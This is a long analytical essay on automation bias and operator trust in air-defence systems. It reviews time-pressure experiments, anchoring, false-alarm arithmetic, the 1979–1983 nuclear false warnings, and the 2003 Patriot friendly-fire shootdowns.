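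Still, differences between the two sets of crews could explain much of the contrast. The Army crews had about three weeks to get used to the van, no formal training course and six nights of testing. A more experienced Army team took 63 seconds on average to assign weapons, compared with 82 for the other teams on their last two nights, but it worked only one session and was probably less tired. The Air Force valued RAND's method enough to order it for 150 radar sites in 1954.

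A crew that copes with many contacts by ignoring the unlikely ones will do well in most exercises, sometimes even when it has learned to ignore the wrong ones. Trainers can detect this mistake only by occasionally hiding the attacker among the contacts the crew ignores.

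## Does time pressure make operators trust the machine more?

An operator who is short of time can ignore unlikely contacts or accept the machine's answer on every contact without checking it. Researchers often assume that hurried people rely more on the machine. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" for this, though one of the studies it cites found the effect in only one of two experiments. The paper uses the assumption to test its proposed measure of how much people rely on AI tools. Participants had either one hour or four to build a web application, and a valid measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores.

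Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. In their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong directions, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. They also say that time pressure can worsen or reduce the bias. Accepting the machine's answer isn't a mistake in itself, and someone who agrees with correct advice may have checked it first, so researchers have to give people wrong advice to measure errors of commission.

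### Experiments against the clock

The common claim that time pressure makes operators trust the machine more has some direct support. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes, McCarley and Keller, 2008) also reported greater dependence under time pressure.

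Relying more on the machine can be sensible when time is short, but the operator has to know whether the machine is more accurate than a hurried person working alone. Suppose that person is right 70 percent of the time. Always accepting the machine's answer would raise accuracy to 95 percent if the machine is right that often, but would lower it to 60 percent if the machine is right only 60 percent of the time.

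In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. A more transparent display helped, but it didn't remove the effect of time pressure. Lower accuracy could mean rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice, but Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, say that people in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had less time.

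Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though people could keep working after it ended. They measured how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its answer was wrong or inferior.

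In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Those who saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle agreed with poor advice 51 percent of the time without the clock and 56 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with the clock or without it. They agreed with poor advice 41 percent of the time without the clock and 59 percent with it, and averaged 76 seconds per puzzle without it and 41 seconds with it.

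The second result is good evidence for the claim, but it probably overstates the change in trust. Hurried people also make more mistakes of their own, and some of those will happen to match the AI's. People who worked without the AI scored 66 out of 100 without time pressure and 51 with it. To separate trust from coincidence, the researchers would need to count how often this group chose the same poor answers that the AI recommended. People who had the AI's advice also lost little by relying on it, since they scored 77 without time pressure and 74 with it.

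Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who relied heavily on the AI in the first half of the session usually did so in the second, whether or not they were under time pressure. A group average can therefore hide a mix of operators who accept nearly everything and others who accept very little.

### Whose answer comes first

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023) describes experiments in which some participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The experiments varied the time allowed for each step. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, giving people less time to revise their answer usually reduced their reliance on the AI, while shortening the time for the first answer did not consistently increase it.

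This looks like the opposite of the common claim, but anchoring, the tendency to stick to whichever answer one has first, may explain both. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, suggests that time pressure causes anchoring because people stop adjusting their first answer sooner than they would with enough time.

Time pressure can leave an operator's estimate closer to the machine's rating or further from it, depending on whether the operator saw that rating before judging the aircraft. Suppose the machine rates an aircraft as 90 percent likely to be hostile, the operator's own reading of its speed and height suggests 30 percent, and with enough time the operator would settle on 60. Each second of thought moves the operator's estimate 10 points towards 60. With only one second, an operator who saw the machine's rating first goes from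 90 to 80, which is 20 points closer to the machine's rating than 60 is. An operator who judged the aircraft first goes from 30 to 40, which is 20 points further from the machine's rating than 60 is.

A luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey also varied whether the machine's advice came before or after people's own inspection. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. When the advice came first, time pressure made their performance worse with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, time pressure hurt only the people working without the aid. In most conditions, a person with the aid still did worse than the aid alone. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, got a similar result in a visual search task. People searched less when they were hurried and when they had an aid, but person and aid together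 always did worse than the aid alone. Hurried people can evidently rely on a machine and still overrule it too often.

Later papers cite the luggage experiment for opposite conclusions. Salatino and colleagues stress that people agreed with many of the machine's wrong answers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that people rely less on a machine when time is short. Both can be partly right, since someone can accept many wrong answers and still reject too many correct ones.

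Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 percent, a participant who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it.

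The 7 percent is a share of all estimates, including many on which the AI was right. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the person had been right without its help. The even split is also weak evidence that time pressure has no effect, because a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed with so few cases.

A finer measure did change, averaging 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. It divides the distance a person moved from their first estimate by that distance plus the remaining gap between their final estimate and the AI's. Someone who first said 20 percent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 and then answered 30 gets 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. But the formula doesn't account for direction, so a person who moved from 20 to 15, away from the AI's 40, still gets 5/(5 + 25), or 0.17. If people's estimates vary more when they hurry, the measure can rise without any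 extra trust in the AI.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data with a statistical model that separates the contributions of the person's first estimate and the AI's advice to the final answer. The AI's advice again contributed more under time pressure, so random variation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the person's own estimate still contributed slightly more than the AI's advice. Both papers describe the same experiment, so the second is not a replication of the first.

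The pathologists relied more on the AI when hurried, even though they had first judged the images without its advice. This is still consistent with the anchoring explanation, because they had two weeks to forget their first estimates and then saw the AI's number before forming a new judgment.

The puzzle experiment fits the anchoring explanation less well. When people answered first, agreement with the AI's poor advice was 36 percent without a time limit and 44 percent with one, although anchoring should have made it fall. The rise is small, and the time limit applied to both steps, so people may not have formed a first answer firm enough to defend. Anchoring is still the best explanation of the conflicting results, but a proper test would vary the order of the steps and the time allowed for each in one experiment.

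On most air-defence consoles, the computer labels a track before the operator looks at it. If anchoring explains the results, this is the order in which time pressure makes operators rely more on the machine.

### Cadets and officers

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's advice. The researchers expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI and so change the decisions, but reported no such effect. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60 percent of the moral dilemmas. Time pressure slightly lowered how responsible they felt. The researchers didn't report how often participants followed wrong advice, so the study can't show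 whether time pressure made them trust the AI more.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a test that 702 civilians of similar age and education had taken three years earlier. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

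Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that the cadets' trust in the machine was better calibrated. The gap could also reflect a difference in skill. In the untimed practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

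The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure seems misleading because it counts anyone who didn't switch as having rejected the advice. It probably includes many cadets whose first answer was already correct, since the 516 cadet trials behind it are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice.

The experiment did not test time pressure separately, because the researchers varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft was visible. In both military studies, participants saw the AI's advice only after looking at the case themselves, so anchoring on their first impressions should have made them less likely to follow it. Neither study gives much reason to expect the same resistance from operators who see the machine's answer first.

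### When most alarms are false

In all of these experiments the machine produced an assessment of every case. But a warning system is silent most of the time, and an operator has to interpret its silence as well as its alarms.

Suppose 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, and an alarm catches 99 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is true is therefore

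99/(99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The alarm is wrong about only 1 percent of tracks, but ten of every eleven alarms are false because harmless tracks far outnumber real threats.

An operator who ignores every alarm will be right ten times out of eleven but will miss 99 of the 100 attackers. If a check takes 20 seconds, checking eleven alarms takes less than four minutes and finds one attacker on average, which is clearly worth doing when the alarms are spread over a week. When each alarm leaves ten seconds to decide, the operator can't check and must either fire or hold fire. Firing on the alarm alone would hit about ten harmless aircraft for every attacker, so holding fire is usually better, even though it sometimes lets an attacker through.

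Ignoring alarms becomes much more dangerous when an attack begins. If 1 track in 10 is hostile, the same alarm is correct about 92 percent of the time, but it sounds no different, so an operator who has learned from months of false alarms to dismiss it may keep doing so. Conversely, an operator who expects an attack may treat an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being correct as if the chance were 92 percent.

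Silence is far more trustworthy than an alarm in this example, because only one of the 98,902 tracks that set off no alarm is hostile. An operator can therefore have good reason to doubt an alarm but trust silence. Researchers call responding to alarms "compliance" and treating silence as safe "reliance". False alarms mostly reduce compliance, while missed threats mostly reduce reliance because operators start checking the quiet tracks themselves. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms can reduce both, perhaps because people notice them more easily than misses.

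Time pressure could plausibly make operators trust alarms less but trust the absence of an alarm more. A rushed operator may dismiss alarms to avoid checking them, as the operator on the Stark switched his off to avoid distraction, and may also stop looking at tracks that have not triggered one. The advice experiments provide little evidence on this, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission.

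### Approving or vetoing a mistake

The effect of an operator's trust also depends on what the machine does when the operator doesn't respond. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control in a simulated drone task. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four drones, with an aid that was right either always or 95 percent of the time. They performed clearly better under management by consent than under the other two, possibly because they had to look at each proposal before the machine acted on it. The experiment offers limited evidence about how well operators catch mistakes, though, because it had only 12 participants and the aid seldom erred.

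Requiring operators to approve a machine's proposal does not guarantee that they will notice problems with it. Olson and Sarter tested airline pilots who had to approve changes proposed by the cockpit's automation. The pilots often approved a change without noticing that it conflicted with their instructions or would have an effect they didn't want.

Suppose an air-defence system recommends 100 launches, 5 of them at harmless aircraft. The crew has time to check 80, including 4 of the 5 mistakes, and catches 2 of those 4. Under consent, the system fires only when the crew approves, so the crew approves 2 mistaken launches and the last 20 never happen. That lets 19 attackers through and spares one harmless aircraft. Under exception, the system fires unless the crew objects, so it fires at all of the last 20. No attackers get through, but 3 harmless aircraft are attacked instead of 2.

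An experiment would favour consent if it counted only mistakes, and exception if it counted only attackers stopped. If time pressure leads the crew under consent to approve the last 20 without reading them, the result is the same as under exception.

### Three missile warnings

Some of the best-known cases of people refusing to believe a machine happened in nuclear warning centres. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, and at other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of a launch and judged the warning false within minutes, though fighters had already taken off.

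On 3 June 1980, screens at other US command posts again showed missiles, in numbers that kept changing and made little sense. A failed computer chip was putting false figures into NORAD's messages. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed no attack. The fault came back three days later.

In both cases, the officers had a second source of evidence that did not depend on the faulty equipment. If the earlier calculation included a second sensor that was as accurate as the alarm and made its mistakes independently, the chance that a track is hostile would rise from 9 percent to about 91 percent when both sounded an alarm. If the second sensor stayed silent, the chance would fall back to 1 in 1,000. Two screens fed by the same computer would not help in this way, because one fault would put the same false missiles on both.

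Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a new system reported the launch of one US missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision: a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, the system was new and he didn't trust it, and ground radars had detected nothing. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because a missile fired from the United States takes many minutes to rise above a Soviet radar's horizon. He also said he had been far from certain.

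All of these people worked under severe time pressure and none of them simply deferred to the machine, so deference is not inevitable. But they had minutes rather than seconds to decide, and an attack on that scale was already very unlikely. And most of what the public knows about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

The cases can't show how often people judge such warnings well. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so every warning of one has been false, and an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have the same perfect record as one who checked each carefully.

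## What are automation surprises, and why do they happen?

The officers in the nuclear warning centres could tell something was wrong because the missiles on their screens did not fit the other evidence. In many accidents, however, the operator sees nothing odd until the machine does something unexpected, or until someone reports what it has done. Researchers call this an automation surprise. The machine often works as its designers intended, but the operator misunderstands its state or rules.

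Nadine Sarter and David Woods popularised the term in the 1990s through their research on airline cockpits. Pilots of the new computerised airliners kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. In one experiment, Sarter and Woods had 20 experienced pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737. The pilots managed routine tasks well, but many did not know how the flight computer would behave in rarer situations.

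Pilots usually notice an automation surprise because the aircraft climbs or turns when it shouldn't, and they can often switch the autopilot off in time, but an air-defence crew may not learn of one until a missile has hit the wrong aircraft.

### Where surprises come from

Operators can overlook which mode a machine is in, and the mode changes what the machine does with the same command. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the mode the autopilot was in, the same two digits, 33, set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, which was about four times as steep.

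Hidden rules are harder to check than modes because the display normally shows the mode somewhere. Most of the rules in Patriot's software are hidden, and the system also relies on tables of settings that determine how it fights. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an Army information paper, said soldiers had "minimal" general knowledge of those tables, their origin and their effect on the battle.

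A machine can also apply a sound rule to bad data. On the launcher that shot down Flight 752, the north reference was off by 105 degrees, so the computer plotted the airliner in the wrong direction. The display looked as normal as it would have with the correct alignment.

Other surprises arise when two automated systems interact. For example, one ship's automated gun may classify another ship's decoy as a target. Each crew can fully understand its own equipment and still not know how the other ship's equipment will respond.

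All of these sources may have contributed to Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

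The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer had chosen that symbol because the aircraft's flight met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and the RAF board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew could not tell from the symbol how broad the criteria were. The board also believed the computer would probably have changed the symbol if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's path was changing.

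The missing IFF reply was misleading too. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted query, was working, but the board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The aircrew therefore had good reason to think they were identifying themselves, while the Patriot crew took the missing reply as a sign that the aircraft was a missile.

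The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, but its own explanation of the fault weakens that point. If the whole transponder had lost power, it would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

Accounts differ widely on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than 10 seconds. The Cove, a website for Australian soldiers, reports three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. That interval includes the missile's flight, but it is still hard to reconcile with the board's statement that the aircraft met the criteria as it started to descend and had only just begun descending when the missile hit. The one-minute figure seems the most reliable,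 because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

A minute would normally be enough to call another unit, but this battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

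The inquiry's summary does not name the mode the battery was using, but it describes the crew launching the missile after a decision, which suggests semi-automatic mode.

### The Hornet

After the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby, according to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*. They apparently wanted a second look at each track before anything could fire. The computers could stay in automatic mode, because a launcher on standby would not respond. The precaution also made it easier to forget which mode a battery was in:

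| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Fires if the operator approves |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | Fires unless the operator stops it |

While the launchers are on standby, both modes have the same result, so someone who has forgotten that the battery is in automatic mode will find out only when the launchers become ready.

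Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that one Patriot battery mistook a Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected the jet and took it for a missile aimed at the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile.

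In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) adds details from unnamed sources in the unit, which he had accompanied as a reporter until shortly before the shootdown. The second battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The symbol meant that several batteries were tracking the missile, and it did not look like any false track the crew had seen. The crew could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying as fast as a missile, but the Patriots launched before anyone did.

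The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, had just ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of the Hornets.

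Central Command's summary says instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, the launch was a deliberate decision based on a false picture, not a mode surprise. But Riggs also describes an order to bring the launchers up, followed by an automated launch, and he published his account before Hawley's team began its study. The wording of the order is therefore fairly well supported, but the evidence for what the tactical director intended comes mainly from Hawley.

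The two accounts also disagree about what the crews were tracking. Central Command says they mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars had created a track where there was no object. The Patriot interceptor switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found the Hornet instead.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggests how radars could create such a track. He considers two similar radars following one aircraft. If a pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar 0.1 milliseconds after the first radar's own echo, the first radar can register a false object, or ghost, 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft in the same direction. For an aircraft 9 kilometres up and 20 kilometres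 away, the ghost would be 35 kilometres away and almost 16 kilometres up. Postol calculates that at certain heights and distances, the ghost's speed and descent would match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

The idea is uncertain, as his title indicates, but it fits Hawley's account well. The ghost lies directly behind the real aircraft as seen from the radar, so an interceptor aimed at the ghost could pass close enough to the aircraft to find it instead. The idea doesn't easily explain why two batteries agreed, since each radar would normally place its ghost in a different location.

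If the radars did mislead each other, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed, because it was not independent of the first report and the second battery's own radar may have helped create the false track.

About 100 miles further south, according to Riggs, another battery saw the second Hornet's label change from unknown track to ballistic missile. That crew also had orders to launch, but it had more time, and its officers checked the flight data and held fire. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what either crew saw. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and the missing recordings strengthen his objection.

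### Friendly systems acting on each other

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The AI Incident Database reproduces a report that the pilot, warned that a radar had targeted him, assumed it was an enemy's. He fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. AP reported no American casualties.

The F-16 pilot faced much the same problem as the soldiers who shot down the Tornado. He had a machine's warning that something was targeting him, and little time to find out whose system it was. The Tornado crew's deaths may also have made pilots readier to believe that a Patriot could kill them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied crews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called control aircraft to make a Patriot break its lock.

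Such defensive moves can make matters worse. If an aircraft dives to escape a radar, the radar's computer may be more likely to classify it as a missile, and the radar's crew may take the sudden manoeuvre and missing reply as signs of an attack. No public account shows that this happened in 2003, but a similar chain of reactions occurred between ships in 1991.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi shore battery fired a Silkworm missile towards the US battleship Missouri off Kuwait. The Missouri launched chaff to mislead the missile. A few miles away, the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun set to select targets automatically. According to Pentagon records, the gun locked on to the Missouri's chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the battleship. Nobody was seriously hurt. The British destroyer Gloucester shot down the Silkworm.

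The incident appears in a Pentagon study of depleted uranium, the metal in the gun's rounds, so the public description is short. It doesn't explain why the gun fired at chaff, which soon slows down and drifts with the wind, when it was designed to stop fast, approaching missiles. Chaff is meant to give radar a false target, and here it misled a friendly radar, whether or not it also misled the enemy's.

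To prevent this, the Missouri's crew would have had to know what mode the Jarrett's gun was in, or the Jarrett's crew would have had to know that chaff was about to appear. Ships have to share this information before an attack, when they agree who will use chaff, in which direction, and which guns may fire without an order.

### Warnings before the shootdowns

The crews' organisation already knew about some of the problems that surprised them in 2003. Hawley reports that Patriot had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and information about it did not reach crew training or standard procedures. Planners assumed operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

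There were also warning signs from the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports at least 60 false missile alarms in the Kuwait area, most probably caused by misread satellite data, and treats Patriot's own false detections as a separate problem. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The year after the war, he wrote a paper warning the Army about automatic mode, and he says a member of the 2003 investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is his own recollection, and a general warning about automation is easier to confirm than a specific one. The test results are stronger evidence because they concerned the same function that failed.

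The most direct warnings came just before the invasion. While Riggs was with the battalion that later shot down the Hornet, he saw soldiers watching what appeared to be a ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The battalion reported false tracks up the chain of command every day, but the company's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks. Douglas confirms that Patriot sites in different countries did not share information about such anomalies.

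The crews near Karbala therefore knew that the system could display missiles that didn't exist, but they had no reliable way to recognise a false track. Experience may have misled them, because a track that looked different from earlier false ones seemed more credible.

### Hawley's explanation and its rivals

Hawley traces both shootdowns to what he calls undisciplined automation. Designers automated what they could and left operators to handle the rest, without establishing what that work was or whether people could do it. Crews became supervisors, but the Army kept training them in set drills and put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. He argues that by the time the war began, crews were likely to accept the computer's answer whether or not it was right.

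Michael Vane, the general who asked for Hawley's study, described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better knowledge of the system could help an operator use that minute well, for example by checking a doubtful missile's speed first, though it would not remove the boredom.

Evidence from outside Hawley's laboratory supports his point about training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. The crew that shot down the Tornado had met the Army's standard, and the RAF board called them fully trained. But the board noted that their training had focused on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms, which they needed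 to do.

Hawley's case also has weaknesses. When Vane commissioned the study, he already suspected a lack of vigilance and too much trust in the machine, and he did not want another detailed reconstruction of the shootdowns. Hawley's model explains how the organisation made such accidents likely, but it can't show what any particular operator was thinking. Some of the reports it relies on are classified.

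Hawley's figure of 18 percent comes from the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired at, of which nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the long-run share of friendly aircraft could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The figure is also weak evidence of how often the software was wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (Defense Science Board, 2005). If the computer had labelled an aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 1,000, crews would have seen about 41 such errors, compared with nine real missiles.

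This arithmetic supports a rival explanation, that the software was unsuited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It mislabelled the aircraft in both cases, and neither crew would have had a reason to fire otherwise. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued that crews who can't tell an aircraft from a missile need much stricter rules for firing. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists software changes to identification, classification and the matching of tracks among its remedies, so the Army evidently thought the software could be improved. But no software will label every track correctly, and Hawley's explanation addresses what happens when a label is wrong.

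Missing links to other units explain the Tornado shootdown much better than the Hornet shootdown. The crew that fired on the Tornado was nearly cut off from other units, whereas the crews near Karbala were in contact with their command post, and that contact spread the mistake. More links between Patriot units would not have helped if they all carried the same false track, but a link to someone who knew where the Hornets were might have. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's control aircraft could not yet combine their tracks into one reliable picture.

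Identification failures also explain only one of the cases well. The Defense Science Board says that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and the RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's account centred on the transponder, but the British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. Even a perfect transponder might have made no difference for the Hornet, because if the crews were tracking a ghost, there was no aircraft at that position to reply.

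Of these explanations, only Hawley's covers both shootdowns from the moment the wrong label appeared, but other failures are needed to explain the label itself. A 2006 Army test of new Patriot software, meant to correct many of the faults from Iraq, could have helped separate the causes. Hawley reports that conditions likely to cause friendly fire still occurred far too often, and he sees this as evidence that training mattered. But the crews had again trained badly for the test, and the recurring problems included technical faults such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. The test showed that the new software was not enough, but it did not show how well properly trained crews would have done with it.

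The day after the Hornet's loss, the screen of the battery that had fired on it showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with its command post. Riggs's sources say that the crew had authority to fire but did nothing because they no longer trusted the system. The crew believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. There had been no time for new software or training, but the crew had learned what the system could get wrong.

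## What happens when people fall behind the machine?

The Patriot crew that held fire in April 2003 had a day to absorb what had gone wrong the night before. A crew that has to recognise an error during an attack may be working from a picture that is minutes old, and it has no time left to catch up.

### How an operator falls behind

The operator in the earlier example can keep up with six tracks by checking each for 20 seconds and then leaving it for 100. If four more arrive, checking all ten takes 200 seconds, so each track goes unchecked for 180 seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 45 kilometres in that time, and could turn towards the ship unnoticed.

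To keep to the old schedule, the operator has to cut each check from 20 seconds to 12. Reading a track's height and speed takes only a few seconds, so the operator will probably drop the call to another unit first. Yet that call may be the only part of the check that doesn't depend on the ship's own computer. Without it, the operator still looks at every track as often as before but rarely learns anything that could show a label is wrong.

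While operators are behind, an early guess can become accepted as fact. One operator calls a track a "possible fighter", a second repeats it without the "possible", and a third, who joins the circuit later, hears only "fighter". Any of them could ask where the label came from, but asking also takes time.

The longer an operator has been away from a track, the longer it also takes to correct a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that working out what an aircraft has been doing takes 10 seconds, plus 1 second for every 10 since the operator last looked. That comes to 20 seconds for a track last checked 100 seconds ago and 40 seconds for one last checked 300 seconds ago. An operator who notices something odd with 30 seconds left has time to step in on the first track but not on the second. The queue model omits this problem because its checks take no longer when the operator is behind.

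### Taking over from a working machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, yet count on an operator to take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work, but the operator gets less practice than someone who does the job by hand.

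Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time. She also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that makes decisions faster and from more factors than they can. They can't redo its calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the answer looks plausible.

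Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, tested it with Esin Kiris in 1995. People made decisions in a simulated navigation task with help from an expert system whose authority varied. When the system failed, people who had relied on it heavily took longer to decide for themselves. They had noticed the facts on the screen about as well as the others but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working a problem out to watching a machine solve it.

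Endsley and David Kaber's 1999 experiment is closer to air defence, because people had to remove targets moving towards the centre of a radar-like screen. They recovered less well from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. But when the machine chose among the options, people understood the situation better, perhaps because they had more time to look at it. So automation doesn't always make people less aware, and its effect may depend a good deal on which part of the job they give up.

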